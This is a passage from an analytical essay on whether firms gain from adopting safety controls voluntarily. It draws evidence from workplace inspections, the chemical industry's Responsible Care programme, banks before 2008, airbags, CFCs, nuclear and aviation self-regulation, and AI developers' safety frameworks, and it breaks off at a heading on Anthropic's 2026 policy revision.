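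The same three researchers later studied a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Inspections cut injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by about 4% over four years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of statistical significance. Within three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery, which would make the measured effect too small. The researchers again found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

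An inspection cost the federal agency about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented. These figures exclude anything employers spent to fix the problems inspectors found. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

If that is right, many employers had been passing up safety measures that would have saved them money, as Porter and van der Linde would predict. But the trials' finding of no detectable job loss doesn't rule out a small net cost, because the effect of a measure costing a company 0.1% of its sales would be hard to detect in the survival or employment of a few hundred workplaces.

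The 20% cut in injuries from a voluntary certificate looks high next to the 4% to 9% cut from a government inspection in the trials, perhaps because matching missed some of the selection effect. But a certificate brings yearly audits and a whole set of procedures, so it could reasonably do more than one visit.

Denmark exempted certified workplaces from labour inspections and marked them with a smiley face on the inspectorate's website. If certification audits prevent about as many injuries as the inspections they replace, injuries will not fall after certification, even though the audits work. The exemption also gives workplaces a reason to certify other than safety.

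### Safety at plants that may soon close

Inspectors press plants to be safer, but competition can have the opposite effect. *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) studied American factories between 1996 and 2007, when imports from China grew rapidly.

In their model, a manager has a fixed amount of time to divide between making workers produce more and keeping them safe. Extra output brings in money now. Most of the cost of an injury comes later, through higher insurance premiums, lost customers and the training of replacements, and the plant pays it only if it is still open. The expected cost of an injury is then

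c / (r + d + s)

where c is the yearly cost just after the injury, r is the interest rate, d is the rate at which the cost fades, and s is the yearly chance that the plant closes.

Suppose c is $10,000, r is 5% and d is 10%. A plant with a 5% yearly chance of closing loses 10,000/0.20, or $50,000, from an injury. If cheap imports raise that chance to 35%, the same injury costs the plant 10,000/0.50, or $20,000, though it harms the worker just as much. A safety measure that costs $30,000 for each injury it prevents saves the plant money before the imports arrive but not afterwards.

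Testing this requires separating competition from demand. When American customers buy more of a product, imports rise and domestic factories also run at full capacity, so injuries could rise without any competitive pressure. McManus and Schaur therefore used two measures of imports that should not depend on American demand. One isolates import growth that originated in China, and the other uses a 2001 change in American tariff policy.

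Imports from China grew by 128% over five years in the average industry. By the first measure, growth of that size added about 13 percentage points to the five-year growth in injury rates at the smallest tenth of plants and about 10 points at the median plant. The largest plants showed no significant increase. By the tariff measure, the increase at the smallest plants was about 6 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. McManus and Schaur estimate that Chinese competition caused between 62,000 and 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year from 2001 to 2007, about 7% of all cases in American manufacturing.

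Workers who fear for their jobs tend to hide injuries, so the real increase may have been larger. They may also take more risks to keep a plant open, so managers may not have caused all of the increase.

The result fits the Oregon finding that safer organisations were more likely to close, since a plant may be able to stay open longer by neglecting safety. It also matters for adopting any control early, because a company that may not exist in three years gets little from a certificate that wins customers in year four, or from A, its advantage when a law arrives. A secure company can therefore gain by adopting a control while a struggling rival loses by doing so, even if the control has the same costs and benefits everywhere.

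### Responsible Care without outside checks

Chemical companies came under pressure from public opinion after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for others' accidents. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

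King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the programme's six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes told companies to keep reducing their waste but not by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress in a report that its chief executive signed and nobody outside checked. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

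King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of factories' toxic emissions. They covered 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

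Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were large companies, well-known ones, and those that made little besides chemicals. Safety certificates, by contrast, attract workplaces that are already safer. An auditor has to approve a certificate, whereas a dirty company could join Responsible Care and look the same to outsiders as a clean one.

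Members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, though this finding is less certain. Once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, because that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. But King and Lenox found no evidence in any of their tests that members improved faster.

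Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* handles the selection effect better by using the fact that a company decides whether to join, but each of its plants pollutes separately. If officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like that one with non-members' plants gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

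Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, programme membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and some versions of the analysis linked it to a 7–9% increase in toxic air pollution. In the final version, which covers 3,278 plants, the estimated increase in total toxic pollution is 15.9%, about as much as the average plant cut in four years. The method assumes that cleaner processes don't spread between plants owned by the same firm, such as Dow's plants in New Jersey and Louisiana. If they do, the estimates make membership look better for pollution than it was, so this spread can't explain the higher pollution found at member plants.

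One reason membership might increase pollution is that companies can point to the programme when campaigners or neighbours criticise them. This reduces the pressure on them to spend money on cutting emissions.

### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same programme may have prevented accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched membership records with federal reports of 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and again corrected for the companies' choice to join.

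| | Serious accidents a year per 100 plants |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, actual | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, actual | 1.59 |
| Members' plants, as the model predicts them | 1.32 |
| Members' plants, if they had not joined, according to the model | 4.31 |

The model implies that membership prevented 69% of members' serious accidents and avoided between $180 million and $800 million in damage a year.

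This estimate is shaky. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents alone is not significant. It also depends on the last row of the table, which implies that members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants if they had been outside the programme. Members' plants may well be more dangerous, but nobody can observe how many accidents they would have had without joining.

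If the accident result is right, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and raises its insurance and liability costs, and that a company can prevent many accidents by getting senior managers to focus on safety. Cutting toxic emissions usually requires new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people who live nearby. In the expression for V, a safety code has a large R and a small C, while a pollution code has a small R and a large C. A voluntary programme that covers both can therefore reduce the harm that companies pay for without reducing the harm that falls on others.

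### What members gained

Responsible Care seems to have paid off for chemical companies even though it did not reduce their pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations.

| Period | Typical fall in the shares of other companies in the same line of business |
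|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Close to zero |

The improvement came when the accident happened at a member's plant. Barnett and King suggest that the programme reassured people by opening plants to visitors and coordinating quick responses to accidents. Fading memories of Bhopal could produce the same pattern, but the time since the disaster did not explain it.

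Companies that stayed out gained as much protection as members did, so the protection gave firms little reason to pay for membership. A very large chemical company might still join because it has so much to lose from the industry's poor reputation.

Members did get one benefit of their own. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned visits from federal safety inspectors, and possibly gentler ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. The lottery studies suggest that workers are worse off when planned visits stop, so part of the members' gain may have come at their workers' expense.

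### Responsible Care with outside checks

Critics had long said that the programme needed independent auditors. In 2002 Terry Yosie, who ran it, replied to Lenox's findings by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required every member to get outside certification.

Two studies found that certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities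 over the same years.

One reason may be that the auditors, like those for ISO 14001, check a company's management system and not its results. Certification also had less to add because government rules had come to cover most of the same activities, for members and non-members alike. Phillips reported in 2006 that these rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

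Toffel found that ISO 14001 reduced pollution at American factories, which shows that outside certification can work. But those factories chose to be certified, whereas Responsible Care members had to accept certification or leave the association. Some members may have bought the cheapest audit that would pass, as reluctant British companies seem to have done when the law required one.

The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% relative to output since 2017. These figures have no comparison group. King and Lenox found that toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, but that members did no better than non-members.

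### Banks before and during the 2008 crisis

Managers of an unsafe chemical plant get warnings from minor accidents, but a bank that takes too much risk may make only profits for years.

Suppose a bank's chief risk officer stops it from buying $6 billion of mortgage securities that would earn $60 million a year more than safe assets. Each year there is a 5% chance of a housing crash in which the securities would lose 30% of their value, or $1.8 billion. The bank's shareholders have $1 billion invested in it, which is the most they can lose. Its lenders, or the government that insures its deposits, would bear the other $800 million.

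| Effect of the risk officer's veto | Calm year | Crash year | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| On everyone together | −$60 million | +$1,740 million | +$30 million |
| On shareholders | −$60 million | +$940 million | −$10 million |

The veto loses money in 19 years out of 20. The chance of ten years without a crash is 60%, and in that case a rival without a risk officer will have earned $600 million more. Traders whose bonuses depend on profits will argue that the risk officer is too cautious, and they will be able to cite the accounts as evidence.

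The bottom row shows a further problem. Even shareholders who correctly foresee the crash would rather do without the veto. Lenders could correct this by charging reckless banks higher interest, but deposit insurance and the expectation that the government will rescue a large bank give them little reason to check whether a bank is reckless.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with strong risk controls did better when the crash came. They scored 74 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, on questions such as these:

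- Does the bank have a chief risk officer?
- Is that officer among its five best-paid executives, and how does the pay compare with the chief executive's?
- Do the directors who oversee risk have banking experience?
- How often does their committee meet?

Pay serves as a measure of power, on the reasoning that a poorly paid risk officer is unlikely to overrule a star trader.

Banks with high scores in 2006 entered the crisis with fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In 2007 and 2008 a smaller share of their loans went bad, and option prices implied that investors were less afraid of a large fall in the banks' shares. Their shares also did somewhat better, though the evidence for that is weak. Banking supervisors from five countries similarly reported that well-managed banks began to cut their risks in 2006, when mortgage securities were still easy to sell and insurance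 against losses was cheaper.

These results come from comparing different banks, and cautious banks may choose both strong risk officers and safe investments. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself between 2000 and 2008. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year fell by 0.62 standard deviations, and its day-to-day risk fell by about as much. This comparison removes lasting differences in caution between banks, but not changes of attitude within a bank, for example when a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the mortgage securities in the same year.

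Ellul and Yerramilli's finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that large banks with a risk committee in 2006 came through the crisis no better than those without one. Their score depends largely on how much power and experience the people in charge of risk have, while the other comparison was based only on whether a committee existed.

Other research that Ellul and Yerramilli cite found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closely aligned with shareholders' interests did worse in the crisis than other banks. This fits the example's bottom row. If shareholders gain from risks whose losses fall partly on lenders and the government, an executive who serves shareholders well will take those risks.

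Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores also earned better share returns relative to risk, which suggests that shareholders gained from the control. But their nine years of data include one of the worst banking crises in a century. In the example, a crash comes once in 20 years, so a nine-year sample that contains one makes the veto look more profitable than it is on average. A sample that ended in 2006, before the crisis, would have made it look less profitable.

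## Case histories: airbags, ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Case histories record the order of events and the reasons managers gave. Statistics can show that banks with powerful risk officers lost less in 2008, but not why some boards gave their risk officers power. One company that gained nothing from adopting a risk control early is enough to disprove the claim that early adoption always pays, but case histories can't show how often it pays. In each of the four cases here, a regulator was already active or a mandate was in prospect, so none shows what companies do when they expect no law.

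The choice of cases also creates a bias, because people remember the successes. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who want to make AI systems safe often draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation, two industries known for having become safer. The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster for the US government, admired the nuclear industry's self-policing but also described two schemes that failed:

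- In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market.
- Electric utilities managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and the EPA held back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons.

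### General Motors and the airbag

The US government first planned to require 1972 model-year cars to have automatic protection, which shields people in a crash without any action on their part. Carmakers got the rule delayed, but General Motors (GM) went ahead with airbags. In 1973 it built 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas with them for fleet customers, and then offered them as an option on several large 1974 Oldsmobiles and Buicks and most Cadillacs, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Out in Front*. A GM vice president told a Senate committee that the option would cost about $200, at a time when the rule was due to cover all 1976 models (newspaper report quoted by MotorBiscuit).

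GM expected to sell 100,000 cars with airbags but built about 10,000, according to Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt*. At $200 each, the option would have brought in about $2 million instead of $20 million. GM dropped the option in 1976.

The road-safety regulator later paid consultants to find out why so few people had bought GM's airbags. They read programme documents and interviewed dealers and consumers. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) concluded that a seller must first calm the fears and doubts that let buyers dismiss airbags as not worth the money. The regulator was promoting airbags at the time, so it had reason to prefer an explanation that pointed to a problem better marketing could fix. An earlier failure also suggests that price was not the only obstacle.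 Ford offered seat belts for just $9 in its 1956 safety campaign and gained no competitive edge (Arbel, 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*).

GM also couldn't prove to buyers that airbags saved lives. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) reported that about 11,000 GM cars with airbags had covered more than 400 million miles, too few for statistically valid conclusions. The US road death rate was then roughly three per 100 million miles, so about 12 deaths would be expected over that distance without airbags. If airbags prevented a quarter of them, there would be nine, but a total that small often varies by three or four by chance.

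GM's experience with airbags seems to have been worth little to it under the mandate. Around 1980 the government planned to phase in automatic protection between the 1982 and 1984 model years. According to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, GM's president told the transportation secretary that large 1982 cars would meet the rule with airbags, then telephoned to withdraw the promise. Most other companies planned to use automatic seat belts, and Nader names Mercedes-Benz as the only exception. Nader was campaigning for airbags and is a hostile source on GM's motives, but the reversal matters more than the motives because GM had the most airbags on the road and still decided not to use them to comply.

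After further delays, the rule took effect in stages from the 1987 model year, and carmakers could still meet it with automatic belts. GM's airbag experience therefore gave it no protection that a rival without that experience lacked. In the expression for V, A was close to zero because the mandate specified a result that a different control could achieve. The delays also hurt GM, because the airbag option it launched two years before an expected mandate turned out to be more than a decade early.

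### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and to clean electronics. DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reconstructs how DuPont moved from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them.

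| Date | Event | DuPont's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Two chemists propose that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light | Opposes limits, helps fund research, and promises to stop production if credible research shows a significant threat |
| Late 1970s | Consumers and then regulators turn against CFC aerosols | Identifies substitutes, all too toxic or too costly |
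| 1980 | The EPA proposes limits on other uses | Helps organise a lobby group to resist them |
| Early 1980s | New reports cut the predicted ozone loss to 2–4% | Stops funding research on substitutes |
| 1985–86 | British scientists discover the Antarctic ozone hole | Calculates that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and supports international limits |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves production by 2000 | Supports it, but still holds that the science does not justify immediate cuts |
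| March 1988 | A scientific panel finds ozone already falling over the northern hemisphere | Announces within a week that it will stop making CFCs |

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed its position partly because it expected to profit from substitutes. CFCs had become a poor business. When Americans gave up CFC aerosols, US producers lost about 20% of the global market and had too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation for over a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. They also required complex engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few companies could make them.

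DuPont could not create a market for CFC substitutes alone. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contains $2 of CFCs, and a substitute costs seven times as much. A manufacturer that switches pays $12 more per refrigerator for a benefit its customers won't notice, while its competitors pay nothing extra. If a law makes every manufacturer switch, refrigerators cost about 2% more and few people stop buying them. DuPont therefore needed a mandate, which would also raise its own rivals' costs because small producers could not easily make the substitutes.

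DuPont also needed the mandate to bind producers abroad. It had already seen European producers keep selling CFCs for aerosols after the American market collapsed. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA and won a settlement that required a decision on US production by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the government realised that without a treaty only US companies would have to stop using CFCs.

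DuPont's managers gave a different reason. The chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the 1988 decision. Even if so, managers had considered the commercial consequences two years earlier. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the 1988 announcement as speeding up a change already under way.

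DuPont's spending is evidence against both the managers' account and the idea that the company had long planned to profit from a ban. According to Greenpeace's case study, *Du Pont*, the company's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975, and the company suspended research on alternatives once the Reagan administration took office. A company following the evidence might have kept a modest research programme going in case the early predictions proved right, and one planning to profit from a ban would certainly have done so. Cutting the research makes most sense if DuPont thought a mandate unlikely. In 1986 the ozone hole, the EPA's deadline and the findings of DuPont's own scientists made a mandate look likely, and the substitutes became worth developing. Because all three came within about a year and a half, nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

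DuPont supported the mandate early but did not adopt the control early. Its advantage was smaller than it had hoped. Electronics companies, which bought its most profitable remaining CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited a family of substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Maxwell and Briscoe report what DuPont expected to earn, not what it earned, so the case is better evidence of its motive than of its profit.

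### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The head of one of them, Detroit Edison, explained, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Electricity can come from other sources, so an accident at one plant could lead the public to demand that all of them close.

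This shared danger alone does not make a company careful. Suppose 26 companies each own one plant. An accident costs the plant's owner $2 billion and each of the other companies $400 million. A safety programme at one plant costs $5 million a year and lowers that plant's yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points.

| Companies that run the programme | Yearly gain to one company |
|---|---|
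| All 26 | +$7 million |
| The other 25 but not this one | +$10 million |
| Only this one | −$3 million |
| None | $0 |

Each company saves $3 million by staying out, whatever the others do. A joint programme benefits everyone only if leaving it costs a company more than that. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, also began with a shared reputation, but it had no such penalty for leaving, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies.

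INPO's own penalty is embarrassment in front of peers. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other operators, inspects each plant every two years. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president shows the chief executives every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5, and the heads of badly graded plants explain themselves. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the rankings "hits you right between the eyeballs" (*Hostages of Each Other*). INPO at first sent its full reports to the whole industry, but this led inspectors to soften their wording, so it began sending each report only to the plant's owner. The reports became franker but were kept from the public.

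Operators also face a financial penalty through their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and charges lower premiums for those with top INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to show that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No company had left when the Oil Spill Commission reported.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can impose the strongest penalty, which is closing a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner resisted INPO's pressure for years, until the NRC ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

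Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that insurance had not been enough either. The operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and from 1975 the law made all of them share the largest losses from an accident at any plant. But they owed their share only after an accident, and they did not start policing one another until after Three Mile Island, when they were paying premiums up front to a joint insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so has an interest in showing that insurance can improve safety if the terms are right.

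Safety and reliability did improve. Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned shutdowns became less frequent after 1979 and that American reactors' output rose from less than half of its maximum in the early 1970s to about 91% in 2010. But over the same years the NRC tightened its oversight, larger companies took over many plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for running reactors steadily. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that at least 62 plants had, between them, 76 unfinished high-priority safety improvements.

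Financial conditions made it easier for utilities to cooperate with INPO. Its 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or about $950,000 each. At the wholesale prices Taylor and Wolak give, a large reactor sells more than $400 million of electricity a year, so the fee is about 0.2% of its revenue. That excludes the cost of following the inspectors' recommendations. But when INPO began, regulators generally let utilities recover reasonable costs from their customers, so a careful company did not lose sales to a careless one.

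### Incident reporting and safety teams in aviation

Airlines also lose business when another airline has an accident, because passengers fly less after a fatal crash. They face more competition than nuclear utilities, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes, yet they cooperate on safety, which shows that an industry can do so without protected monopolies.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that industry bodies were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer. They draw four lessons from each industry for companies that develop the most capable AI. They argue that such bodies can use companies' expertise and resources to deal with new risks, but stress the need to understand how to do this without overburdening companies. They also see a role for government, and make recommendations to national regulators as well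 as industry groups. Because they chose two industries where cooperation worked, their lessons help explain why it succeeded but can't show how likely it is to succeed.

The simplest voluntary control in aviation is a confidential report of a mistake, which pilots can send to the Aviation Safety Reporting System that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names before sharing the report, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports promptly. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes its author's flight into restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of an instruction, making "remain clear" sound like permission to enter. Nobody was hurt, and without a report nobody else would have learned that the wording was dangerous.

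People who report under this arrangement benefit personally, while a company that publishes its own failures usually gets only bad publicity. The arrangement depends on a regulator that can impose penalties, because otherwise there would be nothing to waive. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since it can rise when pilots make more mistakes or when they trust the system more.

Since the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies have pooled their data through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, looked for hazards before they cause a crash, and agreed on fixes. Gizmodo puts the risk of dying on a commercial airline flight at less than 1 in 98 million. Better aircraft, better training and compulsory rules also contributed to that low risk, and no similar country had all of these without voluntary cooperation, so there is no direct comparison.

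Every airline gets the safety team's fixes, so none gains an advantage over its rivals. The team's work pays off by preventing crashes, which would cost the airline involved money and frighten passengers away from all airlines. Airlines can therefore compete on fares and still share what they know about hazards, as long as none wins customers by claiming to be safer.

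## What AI companies have spent and promised, and what it has brought them

Airlines have had decades of crashes to learn from, but generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, became a mass product only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The best statistical evidence since then is about companies that use AI, because there are thousands of them, while only a handful build the most capable models.

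### Companies that use AI

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how the release of ChatGPT affected the shares of American companies outside the technology sector. They reasoned that the release made investors think about both what AI could do for a company and what could go wrong, such as a leak of customers' data or a lawsuit over biased hiring software. They judged how well each company managed such risks by its ESG rating, an outside agency's score for its handling of environmental, social and governance matters, as of a month before the release.

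The worst-rated fifth of companies had an average abnormal return of −2.9% from the day before the release to ten trading days after it, compared with +1.0% for the best-rated fifth. Most of this gap came from the worst-rated companies' poor returns. After adjusting for size, debt, industry and similar traits, the worst-rated fifth returned 2.3 points less than the middle fifth, while the better-rated groups did not differ significantly from the middle.

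The ratings mattered mainly at companies heavily exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang counted a company as exposed if it was above the median on three measures: growth in the share of its staff with AI skills, how much of its work AI could do, and how much data it held. About 17% of companies qualified. Among them, the worst-rated fifth did 4.8 points worse than other companies. At less exposed companies, the rating made no significant difference. Only the social part of the rating predicted returns, and its score for privacy and data security was one of the strongest predictors.

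Investors could have marked these companies down because they expected lower profits or because they saw more risk. Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts more for badly rated companies than for others, but options that protect against a crash became relatively more expensive for the badly rated ones. The options result is significant only at the 10% level. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors began to demand a higher return for holding these shares.

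That would also explain why the same shares did well afterwards, since extra risk lowers a share's price once and raises its average return from then on. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $10 a year forever and want a return of 8% a year, so they will pay $125 for it. If they become more nervous and want 8.4%, they will pay only about $119, which is 4.8% less. Anyone who buys at $119 then expects 8.4% a year instead of 8%.

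In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated fifth of AI-exposed companies and bet against the best-rated fifth gained about 55%. The same strategy among less exposed companies gained about 16%, with no significant gain left after adjusting for known sources of return. The theory predicts a gain among AI-exposed companies, but a much smaller one. After the same adjustments, their gain was 0.08% to 0.09% a day, or more than 20% a year. If investors had expected the extra risk to last two years, a price fall of 4.8% would have added only about 2.4 points a year to returns. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as luck or unexpectedly good business at the badly rated companies.

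Ceccarelli and Wang put little weight on the size of the gain, because only 211 companies were exposed and the figures leave out trading costs. They rely more on the difference between exposed and unexposed companies. They also tested a second event, the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a dispute that press reports linked to safety. Badly rated companies again did worse, trailing the middle fifth by 0.8 points over three days, but this result is also significant only at the 10% level.

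Better-rated companies had fewer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024, so the ratings carry some information. But the agencies scored these companies before most of them used generative AI, so the scores don't measure whether a company tests its AI systems or limits what they may do. Companies with good ratings may also be better run in ways the researchers could not measure. And investors react to harms that come back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost customers. The study is evidence that investors care about the company's own expected loss (vL in the Gordon-Loeb model), but not that they care about losses to anyone else.

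### Measures of safety effort at the developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are much harder to study. Accounting rules do not require them to report safety spending separately, and such spending would be hard to define. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Promises of resources are hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power.

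Published research is easier to count than spending. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. That estimate covers universities as well as companies, and publication is a poor guide to spending because companies may withhold research that would help their rivals. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes all 10 safety projects but only 10 of the others. Safety would then account for half of its papers but only a tenth of its projects.

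Outside organisations also grade the developers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that one of them, SaferAI, cut its score for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024. Anthropic had just replaced some numerical thresholds in its safety policy with descriptions. SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. Such grades depend heavily on what a company writes down, so a company could improve its grade without changing its practice, or change its practice without affecting its grade.

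Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). That stock is worth about $75 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 share offering. The fund is not specifically for making models safer, and nobody can yet say how much of it, if any, will be spent on that.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*). It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).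 These evaluators also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements are better evidence of openness than of spending, because six evaluators cost very little compared with revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter. The evaluators' findings may matter more, since a developer that has promised to let outsiders publish has a reason to fix problems before they are made public. The nuclear industry's inspectors also pushed companies to fix problems, but they had the backing of an insurer and a regulator.

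### Safety frameworks become a legal duty

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers wrote the early ones voluntarily, and governments began to require them within about two years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
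| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish one |
| August 2025 | The European Union's AI Act begins to require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 begins to require large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it |

The code of practice that accompanies the European law describes how companies can comply, and a framework is part of it. Companies can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's recent sales. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales.

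The advantage of an early adopter when a mandate arrives (A) was probably small for AI companies that published frameworks early, as it was for banks that already had risk committees. A framework costs little to write compared with training a model, and later companies could copy the ones already published. Both laws also leave much of the content to the companies.

The frameworks may have done more to bring about the laws. Once several developers had published one, it was hard to argue that the requirement was impractical, so p, the probability of a mandate, rose. Anthropic publicly supported the California bill before it passed. Most of the large rivals that the law covers already had a framework, so it did not raise their costs much, though raising them could have been a reason for Anthropic's support.

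A law that holds a company to the framework it publishes also gives it a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is safer than a precise one. Anthropic rewrote its policy within two months of the California law taking effect, but the timing may be a coincidence. The company handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents and gives a different reason for the change.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

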